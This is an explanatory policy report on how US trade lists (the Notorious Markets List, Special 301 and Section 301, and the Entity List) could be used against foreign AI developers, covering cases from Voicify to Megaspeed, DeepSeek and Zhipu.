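# Trade blacklists and watchlists as instruments of AI governance

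## What trade watchlists and blacklists are

Trade watchlists and blacklists are official lists of foreign companies, online services or countries that a government accuses of wrongdoing such as piracy, spreading weapons technology or helping a hostile army. Some lists only name their targets, while others also cut them off from goods, money or customers. The United States runs several of each kind, and in 2026 its officials were considering using them against Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI).

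A government that objects to a foreign AI service has little direct power over it, since the developer, its staff and often its computers are in another jurisdiction. A new statute may take years to pass, but an existing trade list already has a legal basis, an office that runs it and companies that routinely check it. The question of how to act against foreign AI services became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

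A government may choose not to blacklist a company even after officials have approved the listing. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in 2025 a US interagency committee approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the main export blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

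### Naming and restricting

A watchlist is an official list that names a target without restricting it by law. One example is the Notorious Markets List, the Office of the United States Trade Representative's (USTR) yearly list of foreign markets reported to aid piracy or counterfeiting. In the latest edition, USTR (2026) named 37 online and 32 physical markets but stated that the list does not reflect findings of legal violations. Nobody has to stop dealing with a listed market, so any pressure comes from others who see the listing, such as a website's hosting company or the market's own government.

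A blacklist is an official list that restricts dealings with those on it. Two American blacklists matter most for AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List, which requires suppliers to have a licence to send US-controlled items to a listed party. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the SDN List, which freezes a listed party's US assets and forbids US persons to deal with that party.

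In practice, watchlists and blacklists overlap, and newspapers use "blacklist" loosely. In June 2026 the Trump administration added Alibaba, BYD and other large Chinese firms to the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). The list legally restricts mainly the Defense Department's own contracts, so it is a narrow blacklist. But *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that the companies also feared damage to their reputations and tougher sanctions later. For a company that sells nothing to the Pentagon, the list works much like a watchlist.

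The Entity List also has effects beyond its legal terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) says that US companies may have dealings with listed firms, but advises them to treat every such transaction as a red flag. A cautious compliance department may well turn down business that the law allows.

None of these instruments was designed for AI. BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The government later widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. USTR first identified notorious markets in 2006, in a report on how countries protect intellectual property, and has published the list separately since 2011.

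### Services, companies and countries

The target named on a list determines who comes under pressure. Naming a service, such as a website or a chatbot, is precise, but the owner can relaunch it under another name.

A listing restricts the purchases or assets only of the legal entity it names. Under guidance that BIS last updated in November 2025, the restrictions on a listed firm do not automatically extend to its parent, subsidiaries or sister companies. This helps explain why BIS listed several companies in November 2026 when it acted over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of routing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. BIS listed seven companies across Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had added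 Alibaba itself to its own list in June, on different grounds and with different consequences.

Naming a country puts the pressure on its government. USTR does this every spring in Special 301, its review of how countries protect intellectual property. This approach can be useful because a foreign government may be the only body able to discipline a developer in its territory. But measures aimed at a country also hurt uninvolved businesses. When the United States imposed an additional 12.5 per cent tariff on Chinese goods in 2026 under Section 301, a related trade law, the cost fell on exporters that had nothing to do with AI.

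### Hosted services, open weights and distillation

How much a listing can achieve depends on how the AI reaches its users. A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. With a hosted service, the developer keeps that file on computers it controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can refuse a customer, log requests and change or withdraw the model at any time. This control is incomplete. American developers ban the use of Claude and ChatGPT in China, but resellers there openly sell access through accounts registered abroad, according to *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026).

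The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, contrasted this with the Huawei equipment that Congress paid to have removed from American phone networks. A technician can find and remove a radio on a tower, but a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that give no sign of its origin, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards, which for one recent Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the committee.

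Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* explains that this can involve querying the model tens of thousands of times to mimic its behaviour. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, and the House committee later wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. China's commerce ministry calls the accusations unfounded and says many US companies have distilled Chinese models, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October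 2026 the US government had put no open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

### What a developer needs from abroad

A trade list hurts its target only where the target depends on someone the listing government can reach. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a congressional hearing that China's weak points in AI are capital, talent and semiconductors. Trade lists mainly affect capital and semiconductors, but a developer that wants to sell abroad also needs software tools, a way to take payments, foreign customers, a place in the app stores and a reputation good enough that others will do business with it. It may also rent computing over a network (remote access) instead of buying chips.

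The table compares these needs with the main American instruments. "Home-market bans" means rules that keep a foreign product out of the United States or out of its government offices.

| Need | Notorious Markets List and Special 301 | Entity List | SDN List | Pentagon list | Home-market bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | Yes: licence needed, usually refused | Yes, from US persons | No | No |
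| Rented computing | No | Unclear: BIS has not treated cloud services as exports | Yes, from US persons | No | No |
| Software | No | Yes, if US-controlled | Yes, from US persons | No | No |
| Investment | Only through reputation | No ban, but a warning | Yes, from US persons | Only through fear of later curbs | No |
| Payments | Only if payment firms choose to act | Not as such | Yes | No | No |
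| Customers | Only through reputation | No: buying from a listed firm stays legal | Yes, US customers | The Defense Department | Yes |
| App stores | Only if stores choose to act | No | Yes, US-run stores | No | Yes, if the rule covers them |
| Reputation | Yes, the main effect | Yes | Yes | Yes, often the main effect | Yes |

The rules on rented computing are the least settled. A Chinese developer that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to use the same chip in a data centre in another country, because BIS does not consider providing cloud computing to be an export. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The think tank IAPS supports closing the gap but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines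 cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Meanwhile, BIS can act against the provider by listing a data-centre company so that it can no longer buy the chips it would rent out.

The Entity List restricts what a company can obtain but not what it gives away, a gap that matters more for AI than for most goods. The Chinese developer Zhipu was already on the list when, in September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The House committee wrote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then. The listing may have slowed Zhipu's work by making chips harder to get, but it did not stop the release, and a free download needs no payment processor or app store through which a government could interrupt it.

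### Four tests for a listing

An instrument can address the right need and still come too late, rest on too little evidence, provoke damaging retaliation or serve a purpose other than safety.

Speed compares how long a government takes to put a restriction into effect, counted from its first reason to act, with how long the harm takes to spread. US authorities opened their inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and listed it in November 2026. AI models advance faster than that. The House committee noted that Zhipu's model reached cyber skill comparable to Mythos Preview's only five months after the American developer of Mythos Preview had withheld it from general release as too dangerous. Restrictions on open-weight models would have to come even sooner, because downloads begin on the day of release.

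The evidentiary standard, or how much proof the listing body must have, is low for most trade lists. USTR names markets that "reportedly" aid piracy. For the Entity List, BIS describes the standard as reasonable cause to believe that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Megaspeed rule relies on the second ground. It cites a "significant risk" of diversion (the passing of controlled goods to forbidden users or uses) but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, does not say that any diversion occurred. A low standard allows quicker action, but allies and courts may find the public case weak. It also leaves open what would count as proof that a model is dangerous. A claim about what a model can do calls for tests of the model, rather than the shipping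 records that can support a charge of chip smuggling.

Listings can provoke retaliation and hurt companies that were never the target, including some in the listing country. On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon's additions, China barred exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to ten US entities, among them the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. A Chinese ministry spokesperson tied the step directly to the Pentagon list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). Restrictions could also hurt American users of Chinese models. China's commerce ministry says that nearly 200 US startups have urged Washington not to cut off their access to these models. The ministry is not a neutral source, but the House committee, which wants less reliance on Chinese models, also found that American businesses are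 adopting them because they are cheap, customisable and competitive with leading American systems.

The last test is whether a listing serves a safety aim or a commercial one. A safety aim is to prevent harm from what a model does or enables, whoever made it, while a commercial aim is to protect the sales, investments or intellectual property of domestic firms. Both can be reasons to act against the same company, yet require different measures. Listing a company for distillation would protect American developers' investment, but it would not affect an equally dangerous model trained without copying anyone, even if that model could enable the same cyberattacks.

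The hardest part of the definition to meet is "whoever made it." The Entity List does not include US persons, so BIS could not use it against an American company that released the same model as Zhipu. The list could still be used for safety, since a government may reasonably use one tool abroad and another at home, but the motive is easier to dispute. When the reports about DeepSeek appeared, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" to hold Chinese companies back (Global Times, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026). A safety listing would be easier to defend against that charge if the government held domestic developers to the same standard and told the target what it must change to be removed from the list.

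## Naming a service: the Notorious Markets List

The Notorious Markets List is the easiest American list to propose an AI service for, because anyone may submit a nomination. The US record industry nominated AI services in 2022 and again in 2023.

### The 2025 cycle

USTR opened the 2025 review on 18 August 2025 with a request for comments in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Nominations were due by 1 October, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and rebuttals were due by 15 October. USTR received 77 comments, according to Piracy Monitor's *USTR’s 2025 Notorious Market Report*. USTR published the list on 3 March 2026.

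Nominators do not have to be American or give their names, but the piracy or counterfeiting they report must infringe US intellectual property. In 2025 they included the Spanish football league, the English Premier League, the Motion Picture Association (MPA) and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA).

In its notice for the previous cycle (Federal Register, 2024), USTR asked nominators for a pirate site's domain name, owner, hosting provider and sources of revenue. It also asked for an estimate of the economic harm and how it was calculated, information on any court cases, and details of what the right holders had asked the operator to do and how the operator had responded. USTR then consults other federal agencies and receives further information from sources such as US embassies.

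USTR uses a loose test to select markets. According to its *2025 Review of Notorious Markets for Counterfeiting and Piracy*, it considers whether a market's owners, operators or users "reportedly engage in or facilitate substantial piracy or counterfeiting", whatever technology they use. It relies mainly on public information and makes no "findings of legal violations".

American companies are ineligible for the list because it is an instrument of foreign trade policy. USTR (2011) asked for markets that "exist outside the United States", and the rule still holds, though the text can mention American companies. In the 2025 edition, USTR reported complaints about counterfeits on Facebook and Instagram and promised to keep monitoring such platforms, but listed neither.

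### What a listing does

A listing carries no penalty, so USTR relies on others to act. One of its stated goals is to "motivate appropriate action by the private sector and governments". A pirate site needs a host, a domain registrar, advertisers and often a payment processor, and any of them may stop dealing with the site because it is on a US government list.

It is hard to tell how often this works. The file-sharing site RARBG was on the list for seven years running and shut down in 2023. USTR linked the closure to a new Bulgarian anti-piracy law, but the site's operators gave reasons that included Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine (RIAA 2023). In July 2025 the FBI, with Dutch help, seized the domain of NSW2U, a source of pirated Nintendo games that USTR had listed in 2023 and 2024, though it might well have done so without the listing.

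Operators with no lawful business to protect can mostly ignore the list. A Swedish court convicted the founders of The Pirate Bay in 2009, and authorities in more than twenty countries have ordered internet providers to block the site, yet it is still listed and busy. Right holders shut down the streaming site zoro.to in July 2023, but it apparently came back as Aniwatch and then as HiAnime, which had over 244 million visits in August 2025.

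Companies that want to look respectable try to get off the list. DHgate, a Chinese wholesale platform that USTR had listed in earlier years, asked to be removed in 2025 in a 98-page public submission and a separate confidential one. The effort suggests that being listed was hurting the company. DHgate described its AI tools for screening out counterfeits and its other improvements. USTR acknowledged the progress but kept DHgate on the list, saying that counterfeits were still easy to find, sellers had learned to get around the screening, and penalties for repeat offenders were weak.

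A listing has no fixed term. USTR drops a market when it closes or loses popularity, when enforcement or cooperation has reduced the problem, or when it is no longer a noteworthy example of its kind.

### The record industry's AI nominations

RIAA first nominated AI services in 2022, under a new heading, "AI Based Extractors/Mixers". These included Acapella-extractor and Remove-Vocals, which separated the singing in a recording from the instruments, and Songmastr, which adjusted a user's track to sound like a chosen reference song. One person ran all three and filed a rebuttal, which TorrentFreak's *‘AI-Powered’ Music Mixer Responds to RIAA Copyright Infringement Claims* describes. The operator wrote that RIAA had never contacted them before going to the government, and that the only copyrighted material the sites had passed on was six links to YouTube videos.

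The rebuttal also raised a problem with any list of AI services, which is that respectable services may use the same technology. Two of the sites ran on Spleeter, free software published by Deezer, a licensed streaming service and a partner of many RIAA members. RIAA had objected that training AI on copyrighted music would be a problem. The operator answered that Songmastr's software involved no training, and later told TorrentFreak that "AI" was more a marketing term than a technical description.

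Even so, the operator removed the six links and deleted the names of famous artists from Songmastr within weeks of the nomination, before USTR had published anything. RIAA did not nominate the three sites again the next year.

On 6 October 2023 the RIAA nominated Voicify for the Notorious Markets List, under the heading "AI Vocal Cloning". A Voicify user pasted a link to a YouTube video and picked a voice, such as Taylor Swift's or Elvis Presley's. The service copied the audio, separated the singing, converted it into the chosen voice, and returned the vocal track, the instrumental track and a finished remix. Subscriptions started at $7.99 a month, according to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Reports AI Vocal Cloning Site ‘Voicify’ to the U.S. Government*.

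RIAA followed USTR's template closely. It gave Voicify's domain, registrar, host (Amazon), source of revenue and traffic (8.8 million visits in a year), and said it believed the registrant lived in the United Kingdom. It accused the service of infringing copyright and the singers' rights of publicity, which let people control the commercial use of their name, image or likeness.

USTR did not include Voicify in the list it published on 30 January 2024. It also did not discuss voice cloning, and it mentioned AI only as a tool that platforms use to catch counterfeits, according to Music Business Worldwide's *USTR’s ‘Notorious Markets’ Report doesn’t mention AI-voice cloning, despite RIAA’s efforts*. RIAA's George York responded by urging "a close look in the future" at AI.

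The list did not explain Voicify's omission, but RIAA's filing suggests possible reasons. Voicify was small compared with the most popular site in the filing, which copies audio and video from YouTube and had 3.7 billion visits in a year. The evidence that Voicify was foreign was thin, since its host and registrar were both American. The AI-specific part of the complaint, about imitating a singer's voice, rested largely on rights of publicity, whereas the list covers copyright piracy and trademark counterfeiting. USTR could have listed Voicify just for copying from YouTube, as it has listed other sites, but that would not have been a judgement about voice cloning.

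According to TorrentFreak's *RIAA’s Flags Latest Piracy Threats, Sees a Future for AI*, RIAA's 2024 submission named no AI service and described responsibly trained AI as a source of new revenue. By then the record companies had taken their main dispute to court, suing the AI music generators Suno and Udio. USTR could not have listed either one because both are American. Voicify continued operating under a new name, Jammable.

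In its submission, RIAA (2025) again nominated no AI service. It mentioned AI only in its entry on KrakenFiles, a file-hosting site that it accused of storing both pirated music used to train voice models and the cloned vocals those models produce. USTR listed KrakenFiles but left out the point about AI. The MPA's filing did not mention AI, as Piracy Monitor noted, although Hollywood studios were suing the video generator MiniMax, which they could have nominated because it is Chinese.

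The day after the 2025 list came out, RIAA (2026) welcomed it and urged "a close look in the future" at voice clones and deepfakes, in nearly the same words as two years before. USTR has since opened the next cycle and chosen high-quality counterfeits known as "superfakes" as the special topic, according to the comment request for the *2026 Review of Notorious Markets for Counterfeiting and Piracy* (2026).

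The European Commission keeps a similar Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List and holds a public consultation for it. RIAA cites a 2024 submission to that consultation by IFPI, the international record industry body. The citation concerns a complaint about domain registrars that withhold their customers' details, so it does not show whether the EU list has dealt with AI.

### Pirate libraries and the developers who use them

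The 2025 list includes no AI services, but three of the listed services belong to Chinese companies that develop AI models: Baidu's cloud storage, Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the shopping platform of ByteDance's video app Douyin. USTR listed them over pirated files or counterfeit goods.

The entry closest to AI development is for LibGen, a pirate library reportedly run from Russia. By its own count, it holds 2.4 million non-fiction books, 2.2 million works of fiction and 80 million science magazine articles. Developers have used such collections as training data. Meta, for example, downloaded books from LibGen to train its Llama models, as emerged in the American copyright case Kadrey v. Meta. USTR does not mention AI training in the LibGen entry. Meta could not have an entry of its own because it is an American company.

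A foreign developer that did the same would be eligible, at least under USTR's wording. USTR's introduction describes listed markets as places that engage in piracy, facilitate it, turn a blind eye to it "or benefit from" it, and a company that trains a commercial model on pirated books arguably benefits. But USTR has used the list against places where the public obtains pirated works, not developers that download a library for their own use. Listing one would also be awkward while American developers faced similar accusations in the United States.

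### Pressure on companies that USTR cannot list

Cloudflare is an American company that speeds up websites and protects them from attack by passing their traffic through its own servers. This also hides where a site is hosted, so right holders complain about Cloudflare every year. MPA (2025) described the company as frequently exploited by pirate sites and called on hosts, payment processors, search engines and others to "work together to reduce support for notorious offenders".

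In its rebuttal, Cloudflare objected that right holders were using the process to push infrastructure companies to take steps "neither expected nor required by U.S. law", which it called "a misuse of this vital trade tool". TorrentFreak (2019) reported much the same complaint from Cloudflare that year. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) also objected to submissions that asked USTR to expand the list beyond its statutory purpose. Some of the filings it cited named Meta, Amazon, eBay and Cloudflare.

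Cloudflare is right about the aim, since right holders have little other reason to name a company in a government docket when the government cannot list it. TorrentFreak likewise observed that RIAA's 2024 criticism of the American registrar NameCheap added pressure even though NameCheap was ineligible for the list. It is less clear whether this is misuse, because USTR openly wants the private sector to act and has widened the list in recent years to include hosting companies and other intermediaries, as TorrentFreak's *U.S. Lists Notorious Piracy Threats, With Focus on Sports Streaming* points out. The better complaint is about procedure, because an American company can be accused by right holders year after year and never get a decision, whereas a foreign company can at least argue for removal, as DHgate did.

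The rule also makes the list uneven. USTR listed DDoS-Guard, a Russian company that hosts pirate sites and, according to right holders, does not respond to takedown requests. RIAA reported that the pirate site 1337x uses Cloudflare, but USTR wrote only that the site "utilizes reverse proxy services". The two companies may deserve different treatment, because Cloudflare has a programme for handling complaints, but readers cannot tell from the list whether Cloudflare meets the standard that USTR applies to foreign firms.

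### What a list of unsafe AI services could borrow

A government could set up a similar list for AI services with poor safeguards, and several parts of USTR's procedure would transfer well. Nominators could fill in a standard form with the model version, the tests they ran, the results, and how the operator responded to their report. The list could also record how often an operator fixes a reported failure or closes an account used for fraud, which is similar to evidence USTR already receives. One right holder told USTR that the file-hosting site 1fichier acted on 0.38 per cent of its takedown requests.

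The rebuttal round is also worth copying. The 2022 case suggests that an operator who wants to stay in business may fix a problem as soon as someone describes it publicly. The round also lets operators correct mistakes about how their technology works. Some evidence would have to stay confidential, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. USTR already accepts confidential filings, but only for business secrets and only if the nominator supplies a public version.

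USTR's treatment of DHgate is a partial model for delisting. The agency told the company what was still wrong, but not how much improvement would be enough. The publisher of a safety list could set a threshold, such as passing a named test, and remove any service that met it.

Other features of the list would not serve safety. It excludes domestic companies, which is harder to justify for a list that only names services than for an export control, because a government can publish a warning about a domestic company without any power over foreign trade. It is also published yearly, which is too slow for services that release new models every few months.

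Finding nominators would be harder for AI models than for piracy. Record companies and film studios lose money to pirates, so they pay people to track them. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and the companies best able to test a model are often competitors of its developer. If the government relied on these companies for nominations, they could easily use the list to hurt their rivals, so a public testing body would probably have to make most nominations itself.

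A listing would put pressure mainly on hosted services. LibGen is the more realistic comparison for open-weight models. Courts in eleven countries have issued orders against it, and US authorities seized hundreds of its domains in 2022, but copies of the library remain online. Listing an open-weight model could still warn businesses considering building products on it.

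## Naming a country: Special 301 and Section 301

HiAnime, a pirate streaming site on the Notorious Markets List, shut down in April 2026. According to USTR's *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026), it operated from Vietnam, whose government USTR had been pressing since at least 2020 to do more against piracy. USTR applies this kind of pressure through its yearly Special 301 review, which is aimed at the police, courts and lawmakers of the country where a site operates and can lead to tariffs. It is unclear whether the pressure closed HiAnime.

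### The three ranks

Special 301 and Section 301 are separate provisions of the Trade Act of 1974. USTR reviews and ranks countries under Special 301. Section 301 allows USTR to investigate a foreign government's practices and respond with tariffs or other restrictions.

The law behind Special 301 requires USTR to identify countries that deny adequate protection for intellectual property, or fair market access to Americans who rely on it. The law defines only the top rank, Priority Foreign Country, and USTR created the two lower ones.

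| Rank | Which countries | What follows | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch List | Those with particular problems in protection, enforcement or market access | Further talks | 19, including the EU, Canada, Mexico and Brazil |
| Priority Watch List | Those with problems that USTR wants to give more attention | Closer talks and, after a year, an action plan with benchmarks; the president may act if the country falls short | Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and Venezuela |
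| Priority Foreign Country | Those with the most egregious practices and the greatest harm to US products, unless they are negotiating in good faith or making significant progress in talks | A decision within 30 days on whether to open a Section 301 investigation | Vietnam |

For the 2026 review, USTR asked for comments on 11 December 2025, held a public hearing on 18 February and published the report on 30 April. It received submissions from 38 non-government groups and 19 foreign governments. Between reports, USTR can review a single country, on its own initiative or at that country's request, and change its rank.

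### The 2026 rankings

In 2026, USTR ranked 26 trading partners and named Vietnam a Priority Foreign Country, the first in 13 years. It gave five grounds: weak enforcement against online piracy, against counterfeiting and against unlicensed software, poor border control, and a lack of criminal penalties for stealing cable and satellite signals. One of its examples was the case against the two operators of Fmovies, once among the world's most popular pirate sites. A Vietnamese court gave both suspended sentences and fined them about $2,700 and $770.

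The EU returned to the Watch List for the first time since 2006, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Returns to Special 301 Report's Watch List* (2026). USTR objected mainly to a planned EU law on medicines, rules that reserve food names such as feta for producers in certain regions, and how the EU is carrying out laws that affect digital copyright.

Other countries improved their position through better enforcement or concessions in trade talks. Bulgaria left the Watch List after its police seized the country's five most popular pirate domains and arrested several people. Argentina moved down from the Priority Watch List to the Watch List after it signed a trade agreement with the United States and repealed limits on what inventors can patent.

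### From the top rank to tariffs

USTR then opened a Section 301 investigation of Vietnam. Vietnam's foreign ministry replied that the country was committed to protecting intellectual property, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam committed to IP protection amid US Section 301 probe* (2026). In such a case, USTR has to decide whether the practices burden American commerce and, if so, how to respond. In its notice on Vietnam, USTR asked for views on both questions but proposed no tariff rate, and companies and trade groups disagreed about whether there should be a tariff at all, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-Vietnam IP Probe Nears Deadline as Companies and Trade Groups Split* (2026) reports.

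The investigation was due to end on 29 November 2026, but USTR extended it to February 2027. By then, seven years will have passed since USTR first proposed a plan to Vietnam for fixing these problems. Vietnamese officials expect a trade deal, which could still include additional tariffs, according to The Nation Thailand's *US extends Vietnam intellectual property inquiry to February 2027* (2026).

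In a set of manufacturing cases in November 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had excess industrial capacity that was "unreasonable" and burdened American commerce. It published a report on each economy and proposed action against them.

The record on China suggests that tariffs do not reliably change a government's behaviour. In 2018 USTR found that China was pressuring American companies to hand over technology and supporting the theft of trade secrets from their computer networks. The United States imposed tariffs, but when USTR reviewed them in 2024, it found that the practices had continued and in some cases worsened. China did revise some of its technology licensing rules in 2019, after the United States had also challenged them at the World Trade Organization.

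USTR also makes threats that it does not carry out. In its 2025 report, it warned that countries on the Priority Watch List could face enforcement action if they failed to address its concerns. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Vietnam Could Face Section 301 Probe over IPR Concerns* points out that USTR then took no such action and repeated the warning in 2026.

### What USTR wrote about AI

The general part of the 2026 report contains three sentences on AI and copyright, under the heading "Other Issues". USTR notes that interested parties have expressed views on using copyrighted works to develop AI. It supports voluntary licensing and legal frameworks "that ensure copyrights are respected", and promises to keep monitoring the subject.

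The passage does not mention AI-generated works that infringe copyright, distillation, or text and data mining, which is copying works in bulk for software to analyse, for example to train a model. Some countries have copyright exceptions that allow text and data mining without the owner's permission. The chapter on China also omits distillation, even though the White House made its accusation against China in the same month. The complaint would have fitted there, since the chapter covers trade secrets and computer intrusions. It may have been left out because USTR had held its hearing two months before the accusation.

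The AI passage is short, but it pleased copyright owners. RIAA's *USTR Special 301 Report Upholds Intellectual Property as US Trade Priority* praised it and added that the report "appropriately shines a spotlight" on overbroad exceptions, including those for text and data mining. This description goes further than the passage itself. RIAA also objects to statutory licences, which let developers use works for a fee even if the owner refuses.

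The International Intellectual Property Alliance, a coalition of the copyright industries, filed its submission to USTR on 28 January and centred it on three threats to the industries' competitiveness (IIPA, 2026). Technology companies used the same review to defend copyright exceptions. CCIA (2026) called limits on copyright "vital safeguards" and warned that restricting lawful access to data could discourage investment in AI. In May, CCIA's *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went further and urged the US government to promote compatible rules for text and data mining abroad.

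Both sides are asking the US government to promote their preferred copyright law abroad. USTR's support for voluntary licensing is closer to what the record companies want, but it does not rule out exceptions. The United States would struggle to oppose exceptions outright while its own courts are still deciding whether training on copyrighted works is "fair use", which needs no permission. In two early rulings, judges found that it was, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

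### How a complaint would proceed: India's training licence

In December 2025, India's industry department published a working paper on generative AI and copyright. The paper recommended a statutory licence for training AI models, with a mandatory collective system for managing the rights.

USTR reported "deep concerns" among both copyright holders and AI developers. Their reasons probably differ. Copyright holders would lose the power to refuse or to negotiate their own price, while developers would have to pay for training that they argue is free under American law. The compulsory licence also conflicts with USTR's preference for voluntary deals.

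If India enacted the proposal, American companies could object in the next round of comments and testify at the hearing. USTR could then criticise the law in its chapter on India and, because India is already on the Priority Watch List, make changing the law one of the benchmarks in its action plan for the country. If India did not substantially comply, the president could act.

The top rank, Priority Foreign Country, would be harder to justify. India is negotiating a trade agreement with the United States, and the law bars USTR from giving that rank to a country that is negotiating in good faith on intellectual property. USTR would more likely raise the licence in the trade talks, where India has other things to gain or lose. Argentina's promotion shows that such a bargain can work.

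If India instead allowed developers to train on copyrighted works without paying, the two American industries would no longer be on the same side. Record companies would complain, and technology companies would probably defend the law. USTR would have to choose between them, and its choice would affect what Indian authors earn and what Indian developers pay.

### Pressure against AI regulation

USTR also writes in its chapter on the EU that it is monitoring how the AI Act and its guidelines affect intellectual property, "including copyright and trade secrets". The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. A novelist may need this summary to find out whether a developer copied her books, but the developer may regard the details of its training data as a trade secret. USTR could therefore use Special 301 to ask the EU for more disclosure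 or for less.

USTR could also apply the trade-secret argument to safety rules. Its examples of forced technology transfer include rules that demand "unnecessary or excessive" confidential information for regulatory approval and then fail to protect it. In its chapter on India, USTR reports complaints that companies must disclose their source code for security testing of telecom equipment. A regulator checking whether an AI model is dangerous might want similar access to internal test results, training records or the model's weights. The words "unnecessary or excessive" leave room for justified demands, but USTR would decide which demands are justified, after hearing from the companies that had to comply.

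Section 301 gives the United States a stronger means of opposing foreign digital rules. It covers foreign practices that burden American commerce, including services and investment, and USTR can use it without first ranking the country. On 21 July 2026, 25 members of Congress asked President Trump to act against European technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They wanted a Section 301 investigation of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the business practices of large platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

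Two days later the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. It found that Google favoured its own services in search results and restricted app developers from directing users to cheaper offers outside its app store. On 24 July Trump announced that the United States would investigate the EU under Section 301 and threatened high tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

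These complaints concerned platform rules, not the AI Act, but American developers could make a similar case against AI rules that raise their costs. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (Feng, 2026) quotes a trade consultant who warned that tariffs could hit European exporters with no direct connection to technology. In June, Trump had threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine unless France dropped its tax on digital services. A government considering strict AI safety rules may have to weigh their benefits against the risk of tariffs on unrelated exports such as wine.

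USTR could in principle use Section 301 for AI safety too. In July 2026 it used the law to impose tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on dozens of economies, citing forced labour, so its use extends well beyond intellectual property. USTR might argue that a government that tolerates dangerous AI developers burdens American companies by exposing them to cyberattacks. Apart from the limits in world trade law, USTR would have to connect the harm to the foreign government's conduct. Special 301 is a worse fit because a country can protect copyright well and still host a reckless developer.

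### Whose interests count

The main criticism of Special 301 is that the United States judges other countries' laws by the interests of its own exporters. KEI (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for access to knowledge and medicines, doubts that the approach even serves the United States. In its request to testify, it argued that USTR has long assumed the country benefits from strong intellectual property rights abroad and from opposing exceptions to them, and called those assumptions "out-of-date". Complete Music Update, a music business publication, thought it might be "slightly hypocritical" for US officials to oppose foreign exceptions for AI training after the two American rulings.

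In response to the charge of partiality, USTR says it makes a "broad and balanced assessment" of each country, considering its level of development, its international obligations, and the concerns of right holders and other interested parties. Foreign governments can file comments and testify. These safeguards help prevent careless accusations, but they do not answer the charge. USTR's list of factors includes "the trade and investment policies of the United States", and Congress wrote the law in 1988 to protect American economic interests.

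USTR objects that China's "social credit" system, which blacklists people and companies that infringe intellectual property, lacks sufficient notice, clear criteria and opportunities to appeal. Special 301 gives better notice, since governments can read the public complaints and respond before USTR decides. Its criteria are only partly clear, because USTR publishes the factors it considers but not how it weighs them. A country that disagrees with its rank can ask for another review, but USTR would conduct that one too.

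## Cutting off supplies: the US Entity List

Unlike USTR, which hears from a government before ranking its country, BIS gives a company no hearing before adding it to the Entity List. The licence requirement for the company's suppliers can begin on the day BIS publishes the listing. An AI developer would miss advanced chips most, but Chinese developers face controls on those chips whether or not they are listed, so it is hard to tell how much a listing adds.

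### How a company gets on the list

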